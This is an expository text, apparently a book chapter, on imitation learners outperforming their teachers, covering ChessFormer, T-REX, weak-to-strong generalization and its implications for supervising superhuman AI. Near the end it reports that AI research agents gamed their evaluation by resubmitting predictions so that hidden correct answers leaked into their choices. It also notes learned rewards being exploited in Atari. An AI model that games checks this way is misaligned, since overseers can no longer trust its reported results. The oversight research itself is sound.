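Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from Lichess and trained three networks, using only games between players rated below 1,000 for the first, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. Each network, called ChessFormer, was a transformer with 50 million parameters that took a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

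Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but the network capped at 1,500 did no better than the players it was trained on.

The cap is the highest rating in the data, so the first two networks outperformed even the best player they had learned from. The comparison is indirect, however, because the players earned their ratings mostly against people, while the networks played Stockfish, which Zhang and colleagues had rated through games against other bots. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 500 points, but it is more likely to explain a gain of 200.

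Maia, an earlier program, had shown the same effect. It is a set of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in a narrow rating range. Zhang and colleagues say their main inspiration was the network for the lowest range, which trained on players rated 1,100 to 1,200 and played at about 1,500. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its Lichess blitz rating as 1,487. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, by a different team (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), reports a smaller gain, with Maia performing at 1,251 against players rated around 1,100.

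### Low temperature as a majority vote

*Temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. It is the τ in the formula AlphaGo Zero used to turn simulation counts into probabilities, but here the network's own probabilities replace the counts. Suppose a network gives a good move a probability of 50% and two blunders 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move half the time. At 0.5 this rises to 66%, and at 0.1 to over 99%. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.001, where the network almost always plays its top move.

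The top move of a network trained on many players is roughly the one most of them would choose. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the lowest-level Maia to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Suppose eleven players each find the right move 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and there is only one wrong move to choose. The probability that at least six of them are right is

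Σ C(11,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed over k = 6 to 11,

where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k players from eleven. The sum is about 0.75, so the majority is right 75% of the time. With 101 such players it would be right about 98% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is like asking one player at random, who is right only 60% of the time.

The vote can pick the good move even if every player usually misses it. Suppose two players each find the good move 40% of the time, and otherwise one always makes one blunder and the other always makes a different one. On average, the good move gets 40% and each blunder gets 30%, so the good move wins.

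A chess network has to infer the vote from similar positions, because most positions after the opening occur only once in the data. Zhang and colleagues checked the result by analysing 100 games that the 1,000-capped network played at the lowest temperature. According to Stockfish, its moves left it with an average winning chance of 40.0%, compared with 37.8% for moves sampled at a temperature of 1. Most of this gain came from large improvements in relatively few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

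A majority vote can't correct an error that the voters share. If all eleven players learned from the same book, and the book is wrong in 20% of positions, the majority is wrong in those positions too, and adding more readers of the book doesn't help. Low temperature can even make shared errors more frequent. If 70% of players fall for a trap, a network that samples from their moves avoids it 30% of the time, while one that always plays the most popular move never avoids it. Anderson and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia networks predict players will make until they reach a rating of about 1,500.

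### The theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can outperform its best teacher at low temperature exactly when its most probable answers are better than that teacher's. In symbols, let R be the expected reward, f₁ to f_k the teachers, and f_max the student that always gives the most probable answer under the teachers' averaged probabilities. Then

R(f_max) > max R(f_i)

holds if and only if there is some temperature below 1 at and below which the student always outperforms every teacher.

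The proof depends on how the student's expected reward changes as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 1, the ceiling on imitation applies, so the student cannot beat the best teacher. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top answer, and the student's expected reward approaches R(f_max). If that limit is higher than the best teacher's reward, the student beats the best teacher once the temperature is low enough.

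Whether the top answer is good depends on the teachers. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is good when a single teacher is usually right but sometimes answers at random, and also when the teachers are specialists who each know one part of the subject and guess at random on the rest.

For example, suppose three specialists each know a different third of the questions and guess at random among four possible answers on the rest. Each is right 100% of the time on one third and 25% on the rest, or 50% overall. On any question, the averaged probability of the right answer is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 50%, while each wrong answer gets about 17%. A student that samples from these probabilities is therefore right 50% of the time, no better than its teachers, but one that gives the top answer is always right. This works only because the wrong guesses are spread evenly. If the two non-specialists shared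 a misconception, the top answer could be wrong.

### Why the gain disappeared at 1,500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. A vote among 1,500-rated players would then correct fewer mistakes.

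To measure diversity, the researchers calculated the entropy of the players' moves in each common position and divided it by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. If there are four legal moves and players split evenly between two of them, it is 0.5. Average diversity fell as the rating cap rose, as their explanation predicts. They could include only positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which leaves out most of the middle game.

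The three training sets differed in skill as well as diversity, so the experiment cannot separate the two. Another possible explanation is that stronger players' moves are harder for a network to reproduce. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a larger network, Allie, on 91 million human games and gave it the players' ratings as input. Against opponents rated around 2,500, Allie performed at 2,136 when it sampled its moves and at 2,260 when it imitated a 2,500-rated player and always chose the move it rated most likely. The second result was still below the level of the players it was imitating. With a small search averaging 50 simulations per move, Allie performed at 2,528.

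In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) found a much larger shortfall. They trained networks of ChessFormer's size on the games of ten grandmasters, whose ratings averaged over 2,800. The networks scored only 58 to 66% against Stockfish's weakest setting, partly because they lost many games by making illegal moves. So small networks can play far worse than strong teachers. But size alone probably isn't what kept the third ChessFormer at 1,500, because the grandmaster networks were stronger when they started from a network of the same size trained on games without a rating cap.

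Monroe and colleagues found that a larger network improves predictions of strong players' moves several times more than predictions of weak players' moves. Weak play is simple but inconsistent, so accuracy in predicting it levels off at around 50% however good the network is. This fits both explanations, since weaker players make more random errors for a vote to remove, and predicting stronger players requires a more capable network. Monroe and colleagues also report that their Maia-3 predicts very strong players' moves better than methods that use search. A model that predicts most of an expert's moves may still play below the expert's level, because one missed tactic can lose a game.

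### Relying on each teacher's speciality

The later paper *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to outperform a group of teachers. *Skill denoising* is the vote described above. *Skill selection* means relying on each teacher where that teacher is best. *Skill generalization* means combining what different teachers know to answer questions that none of them could.

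They tested all three with a network of invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about these facts, and a model trained on the paragraphs then had to complete sentences about them. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. After training on 100 such experts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

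Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test divided equally between the subjects, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own subject and the other writes the rest, a student that samples from that text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The student outperforms both teachers without a lower temperature because the better teacher in each subject provides most of its labels.

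For two teachers a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a student that reproduces this mixture can outperform both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is a teacher's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that the training answer to it came from that teacher, and E is the average over the test questions. In the example, the more reliable teacher has an advantage of 0.4 in accuracy and 0.6 in share of the text, so the average is 0.24. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one teacher is better at everything and also writes more, the average is positive, but mixing in the other teacher's answers only makes the student worse than the better teacher.

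Selection can also overcome a shared misconception. If nine people repeat a myth once each and one expert corrects it 20 times, the most common answer is the right one. In the simulation, GPT-2 reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own topics. But Cunningham points out that in real life, the people who talk most about conspiracy theories or pseudoscience may be the least accurate.

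Frisoni and colleagues built selection into the network itself by joining five of their grandmaster networks with a *router*, a small component that learned which two to use at each step of the calculation. The combined network scored about 69% against Stockfish's weakest setting, compared with 66% for the best individual network. It also outperformed versions whose component networks had trained on random mixtures of the same games, so dividing the games by player helped. The combined network was still far weaker than the grandmasters.

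### Joining facts and demonstrations

Sometimes no single teacher knows the answer, but several know parts of it. If one person knows only who Ada's teacher was and another knows only where that teacher was born, neither can say where Ada's teacher was born, but a student that learns both facts might be able to.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, but on questions that required facts from two experts, it was 34% accurate, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate answer first. Each step was then a question that at least one expert could answer, so the harder task became selection.

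A student can also combine demonstrations. Suppose a robot has two recorded routes from its starting point to a goal, and both pass through the same doorway.

| Route | Steps to the doorway | Steps from the doorway to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second recording | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Combined | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A student that copies either recording takes 12 steps. *Offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without trying anything new, can find the combined route. If each step earns a reward of −1, the best continuation from the doorway has a value of −3. The learner passes this value back to the earlier steps, so the fast way to the doorway gets a value of −2 − 3 = −5, even though the robot that took it wasted time afterward. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls combining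 segments this way *stitching*. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) describes another method, which joins the recordings first and then trains an ordinary imitator on the improved routes.

Imitating whole sequences is less reliable. A Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from a desired total reward, so a user could ask it for a five-step route. But neither recording shows a five-step route, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model may not produce a combination it has never seen. The book cites experiments in which learning values worked better on tasks that required combining parts of different sequences.

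### Learning a goal from ranked demonstrations

Stitching needs recorded rewards. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needed only a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each situation, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If demonstrations i and j have predicted totals R_i and R_j, the network's probability that j is better is

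exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

If R_i is 2 and R_j is 3, the predicted probability that j is better is 73%. If j is also ranked higher, training raises R_j relative to R_i. A second network then learns by reinforcement to maximize the predicted reward. For example, if travelling further made one demonstration better than another, the second network might learn that travelling further still is better than both.

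Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. They hid the game scores from the reward network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

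T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, while an imitation method given the same demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. T-REX's advantages over a pure imitator were information about which demonstrations were better and 50 million frames of its own practice.

A high score didn't always mean that T-REX had learned the right goal. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the program found a repeatable way to score points using a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, the program scored nothing.

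Rankings by people were less accurate. Online workers compared pairs of demonstrations, and their majority judgements were right 63 to 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### Predicting many authors

A model that predicts many people's work may need more ability than any of them has. A weak chess player only has to choose a move, but a network trained on players of all levels has to represent what both a beginner and a master would do. Unless it receives their ratings, it must also infer each player's strength from the earlier moves. Language models likewise have to predict text by writers of differing ability. Cunningham cites Samuel Bowman's argument that language models can outperform people partly because they train on far more data than any person sees.

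The extra ability may not appear in the model's answers, because a model that perfectly predicts a 1,000-rated player still plays like that player. Cunningham gives the example of asking a model where Venus will be on 16 June, which leads it to predict what a person would answer. If it is instead given the Sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" to complete, it has to predict the observation itself. If the model has found a pattern in past observations that no astronomer noticed, only the second prompt may reveal it.

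This is one of five ways Cunningham argues that an imitator can beat people. The imitator can average out noise, draw on specialists, combine different people's knowledge, start with better assumptions about the world, or use *tacit* knowledge, which people apply without being able to explain it. In a simple model, combining knowledge can give an exact answer. Suppose two observers know that three numbers add up to 8. One also knows that the second number is 2, and the other knows that the third is 1. Neither can work out the first number, but a student that learns from both can calculate that it is 5.

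In 2023, Cunningham found little evidence of language models outperforming people. In studies of persuasive writing, the models did about as well as people but not clearly better. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people through better assumptions, and could not find a precise question that a model could answer reliably and no person could. The nearest examples were tasks such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode.

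Later experiments provide evidence for some of these mechanisms. ChessFormer shows that a model that imitates its teachers can outperform the best of them in a real game by averaging out noise. The tests with invented facts show that selection and combination can also work. The two-step questions meet Cunningham's strictest standard because no expert could answer them, but the researchers had designed both the experts and the facts.

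Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Abreu and colleagues likewise say their taxonomy does not cover the discovery of new skills.

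## GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model

The chess networks in the previous section learned from many weak players, whose scattered mistakes partly cancelled out. A student can also outperform a single weak teacher if its pre-training has prepared it well for the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained the company's GPT-4 model on answers from a much smaller model and found that GPT-4 became more accurate than its teacher. They wanted to learn how well people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the small model as a stand-in for the people.

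### How the experiment works

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared its general design and pre-training data, but the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training computation as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" describes the ability of a small model in this family, not the use of GPT-2 itself.

For each task, Burns and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They *fine-tuned* a small model, which means they trained it further on this one task, using examples with correct answers. This model became the teacher.
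2. The teacher labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. This was the student.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy served as a ceiling for the student.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which measures how far the student got from the teacher's accuracy towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

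PGR is 0 for a student that copies its teacher exactly and 1, or 100%, for a student that reaches its ceiling, the accuracy it would have if trained on correct answers. In an additional test on photographs, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%, so the PGR was 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. A stronger student in the same test was more accurate, at 64.2%, but had a lower PGR of 42% because its ceiling was 74.9%.

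### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size, but by very different amounts.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR from training directly on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two labels, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
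| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, and over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

On the language benchmarks, PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student. In chess, it fell as the student grew. Some students trained by very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. Their pre-training data included games by players rated 1,800 or higher, so bad labels could suppress an ability they already had.

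In chess, going from teacher to student through models of intermediate size raised PGR, especially for the largest students. The teacher labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. The same approach brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

A *reward model* predicts which replies people will prefer, and companies use its scores to train chatbots. Of the three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to how people supervise AI systems in practice, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the models to predict the text of the replies, without showing them which replies people had preferred.

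### The confidence loss

With unlimited data, the student would copy even the teacher's mistakes and gain nothing. Students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse, even within the first pass through the training data.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a *confidence loss*, which gives the student some credit for holding to its own answer. It replaces the teacher's label with a mixture:

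target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's rounded answer.

The student's rounded answer is 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight of that answer in the training target. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. If the threshold is 50% and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would pull the student down from 80% towards 30%, while the confidence loss moves it up slightly.

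The formula would also reinforce the student's confident mistakes. Burns and colleagues started α at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels dominated at the start. They also adjusted the threshold so that half of the student's predictions in each batch rounded to 1, because each dataset had about equal numbers of the two labels.

With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly hurt the smaller students. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The confidence loss also reduced the decline in performance late in training. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, stopping at the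 best point would have added 15 points to PGR under ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### What pre-training contributes

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student learned the concepts the task requires during pretraining, not from its teacher. A model trained on many product reviews, for example, already represents in its activations whether a review is positive. The teacher's labels mainly indicate which of the model's concepts the task requires, and they can do this even if some labels are wrong.

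Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 reviews and gets 200 wrong. The concept "positive review" fits 800 of the labels. A rule that reproduced the teacher's mistakes would fit all 1,000, but the student would have to learn it from scratch. The research group EleutherAI compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and what seemed likely beforehand. The labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's rule, but pre-training gives the student an inductive bias toward the correct rule. Enough additional labels from the teacher could overcome that bias.

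Probes offer some support for this explanation. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate on the original model's activations. The same kind of probe reached 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the teacher's flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Burns and colleagues compare this with work by Kirichenko and colleagues on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the right concept well.

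Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pre-training more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training, and trained each to predict which chatbot replies people would find more helpful or harmless. The teachers had about a billion parameters. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. Later versions did, but accuracy eventually levelled off with further pre-training.

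Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear probe could read the correct answer from the pre-trained model. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. Part of this relationship is built into the experiment, because each student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen model. Still, the result shows that models of the same size, with the same teacher, can fail or succeed depending on their pre-training. Pre-training may not be necessary for every student, since Yao and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work in which students outperform their teachers without it.

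### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with the teacher when the teacher was wrong, even though larger students have more capacity to learn its mistakes. Similarly, Stanton and colleagues' image network failed to copy its teacher fully.

Burns and colleagues created teachers with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes to see what happens when a student can easily copy those mistakes. Random mistakes had no pattern for the student to learn, and it became much more accurate than its labels. When the teacher was a simple model that used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes almost perfectly and gained very little.

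A more extreme test added the teacher's opinion to the end of every question, either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", so the student could match the labels just by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 under ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The student had the same pre-training as before, so pre-training alone is not enough when the teacher's answers are easier to predict than the correct ones.

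### Replications and differences between models' errors

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The student outperformed the teacher on all 21 language datasets where the models had room to improve. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original experiment, where the confidence loss also had little effect on models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI also relabelled the data with the trained student and trained a fresh copy on those labels, but this did not consistently help.

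Gains vary greatly from task to task, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that they depend partly on how similar the two models' mistakes are. Because accurate models agree often anyway, a useful measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

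If two models each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so we would expect them to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to use the probabilities that models give to their answers.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the original language tasks. The more similar the two models' errors were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for them. They note that a correlation does not establish that different errors cause larger gains.

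These "weak" teachers were smaller than the students, but after fine-tuning they averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the students started at 75.1%. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' average to 82.5%, and training on correct answers raised it to 86.3%. The teachers' labels were therefore enough for the average student to close about 46% of the gap between the teachers' accuracy and the accuracy reached with correct answers.

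Goel and colleagues then asked whether the students had learned anything from their teachers beyond what they could already do. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students were 71.9% accurate, which fits the idea that the labels draw out existing ability. On questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, they were 42.2% accurate, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of that accuracy may be chance, since the tasks have only two answers and two training runs of the same model will differ on some questions. A student that combined all of its teacher's correct answers with all of the ceiling model's would be 89.2% accurate, so the usual ceiling may be too low.

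Such gains may become harder to obtain as models become more capable. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and a teacher cannot correct mistakes it shares with its student. The teacher may also approve those mistakes, since models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

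### Learning when to trust the teacher

If some of the teacher's labels are more reliable than others, the student could train on only the reliable ones. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer was right. This network needs correct answers for training, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, it trained on one multiple-choice benchmark and then selected labels on five others.

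The table shows one student for each task. The teachers had 0.6 billion parameters for general knowledge and chess and 1.7 billion for mathematics, while the students had 14 billion and 8 billion. Every student for a given task trained on the same number of examples.

| Accuracy | General knowledge | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 18.9% | 0% |
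| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0% | 26.0% | 38.1% |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 87.1% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% |

A weakness of PGR is that it counts accuracy the student had before training. On general knowledge, the student started out far better than its teacher, with a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the student's own starting accuracy. The chess student started at zero, so part of its improvement may come from learning to give a move in the expected format.

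Trusted labels from a poor chess teacher worked better than correct answers mainly because of which puzzles the student trained on. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but easier puzzles alone did not help the largest students. In the few cases where the teacher's move differed from the official solution, Stockfish often rated the teacher's move higher.

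The method also worked in a chain, where each student became the next teacher. This raised the largest student's score on chess puzzles to 48.2%. The method was less successful with OLMo2, a different family of models, whose largest student scored 41.5% when trained on trusted labels and 54.5% when trained on correct answers. The trust network transferred well only between similar tasks. It became less reliable when it was trained on multiple-choice questions and was then used to judge chess moves.

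### Learning from a weak teacher's reasoning

A teacher can also provide written solutions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the teacher scored 59.0% and the student scored 60.2% before this training.

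| Solutions the student trained on | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of the teacher's solutions | 71.2% |
| Only those with a correct final answer | 79.0% |
| Only those with a wrong final answer | 70.2% |

The same student reached 80.2% when it was itself trained by reinforcement learning. Training on solutions with correct answers therefore closed 94% of the gap between the teacher and this version of the student ((79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0)).

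The student improved even when every solution ended in a wrong answer, so it probably learned how to lay out a long solution and then used its own mathematical ability to carry it out. In support of this, a teacher with 32 billion parameters but no training in long reasoning produced a student that scored only 67.2%. However, a teacher could be too weak. Training on all the solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 32.2%, lowered the student's accuracy to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%.

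The best results relied on correct answers as well as weak supervision. Yuan and colleagues selected solutions using the correct answers, and the teacher's reinforcement learning had also used checked answers.

### People as the weak teacher

The original experiment was meant to resemble a person judging work too complex to check, such as a million lines of AI-written code. Burns and colleagues found the results encouraging but concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They also gave two reasons their results might be too optimistic.

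One concern is that the students may have seen good answers in pre-training. Their training text probably included science questions much like those in one of the benchmarks, written and answered by people. A superhuman model's most advanced abilities might not appear in any text, so labels might be less effective at drawing them out. The test on photographs addresses part of this concern, because its students had learned from images without any labels and still recovered 42 to 58% of the gap. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the test provides little evidence about abilities beyond the human level.

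The other concern is that human mistakes may be easier to copy. Models trained on human writing get a lot of practice at predicting people, including their mistakes, whereas the students in these experiments had not trained to predict small language models. Human errors may also follow simple patterns. In one test, Burns and colleagues made the labels wrong on the longest questions, and students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. If human raters consistently misjudge long answers, a model could learn to do the same.

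People may also be unable to label the harder cases. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models improved on chess puzzles overall, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. So training on easy examples may not bring out a model's ability on hard ones, even when the labels are perfect.

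In the later paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better training methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat replies people preferred. The test included data from sources the student had not trained on. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, says each agent started with only a deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data.

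The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. A third method weighed the teacher's labels against the student's own preferences, much as the confidence loss does. Wen and colleagues tried this third method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with data from Anthropic's actual training process. It improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

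The agents also found shortcuts that needed neither the teacher's labels nor the student's abilities. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct answers still influenced which methods they kept. People would lack this advantage when supervising work they cannot check. EleutherAI similarly concludes from its own uneven results that, even if a student outperforms its human teachers, confirming this requires a more reliable test than their judgement.

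## Regression students that provably beat their teachers

The GPT-4 experiments show that a student can outperform its teacher, but large networks are too complicated to calculate in advance when this will happen. In linear regression, researchers can calculate exactly when it will. Like the formula in Samuel's checkers program, a linear regression model is a weighted sum of features. It predicts a number, such as the price of a house. Its error here is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values.

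### A student that halves its teacher's estimate

Suppose a model has a single coefficient, whose true value is 1. The teacher's estimate, made from noisy data, is right on average but has a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1. The student halves the teacher's estimate. The result is 0.5 too low on average, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the student's expected squared error. Halving the estimate also divides its variance by four, so the variance adds only another 0.25. The student's expected squared error is therefore 0.5, half the teacher's.

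*Ridge regression* produces this kind of shrinkage by adding a penalty for large coefficients. If the teacher's estimate is t, the student chooses the coefficient b that minimises

(b − t)² + λb²,

which gives b = t / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the student halves the estimate. Such a penalty is a form of *regularisation*, which means steering training towards smaller or simpler solutions.

The gain disappears if the teacher was already well regularised. Multiplying the original estimate by c gives an expected error of (1 − c)² + c², which is lowest at c = 0.5. A teacher that has already halved the estimate is at this minimum, with an error of 0.5. A student that halves it again has c = 0.25, and its error rises to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

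Shrinking also helps only if the coefficient is small compared with the noise. If its true value were 3, halving the estimate would give an error of 1.5² + 0.25 = 2.5, much worse than the teacher's 1. The penalty is an inductive bias, so it helps the student only when it suits the task.

### Better regularisation and better features

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended this reasoning to models with many coefficients. Their teacher fits a ridge regression to n noisy examples with d features each, then labels new inputs for the student, which never sees a true label. All the features have the same variance, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to about 1. The best penalty for the teacher is then

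λ* = σ² × d / n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in its labels. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and σ² = 1, λ* is 0.25.

If the teacher's penalty is λ* or higher, a student that also uses ridge regression cannot beat it, whatever penalty the student uses. If the teacher's penalty is below λ*, a student with more examples than features can beat it by adding a small penalty of its own. A student with fewer examples than features loses some of the information in the teacher's coefficients. It can beat the teacher only under a further condition, and only with a penalty in a certain range.

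A student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if its regularisation fits the task better. Suppose two coefficients have true values 1 and 0, and the teacher's raw estimate of each has a variance of 1. If the teacher has to shrink both by the same factor, it does best by keeping a third of each, for a total error of 0.67. A student that penalises only the second coefficient, enough to set it to zero, keeps the teacher's value for the first and has an error of 0.56. Moniri and Hassani model this advantage as a direction that the student learned in pre-training, and the benefit grows with the square of that direction's correlation with the true coefficients. In their simulations, the student beat a perfectly tuned teacher over a range of penalties when this correlation was strong, but never when it was weak.

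Pre-training can also give the student features that the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani compare this to conversing in a new language, which takes vocabulary that is easy to learn but specific to that language, and logical reasoning that is hard to learn but useful in any language. In their setup, which uses small neural networks, the teacher learns the easy part but not the hard part in one training step. The student already has the hard part from pre-training and learns the easy part in one step on the teacher's labels, though too much training on those labels could make it forget the hard part. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step the student's weights reflect both parts, which makes a lower error than the teacher's possible but does not guarantee it.

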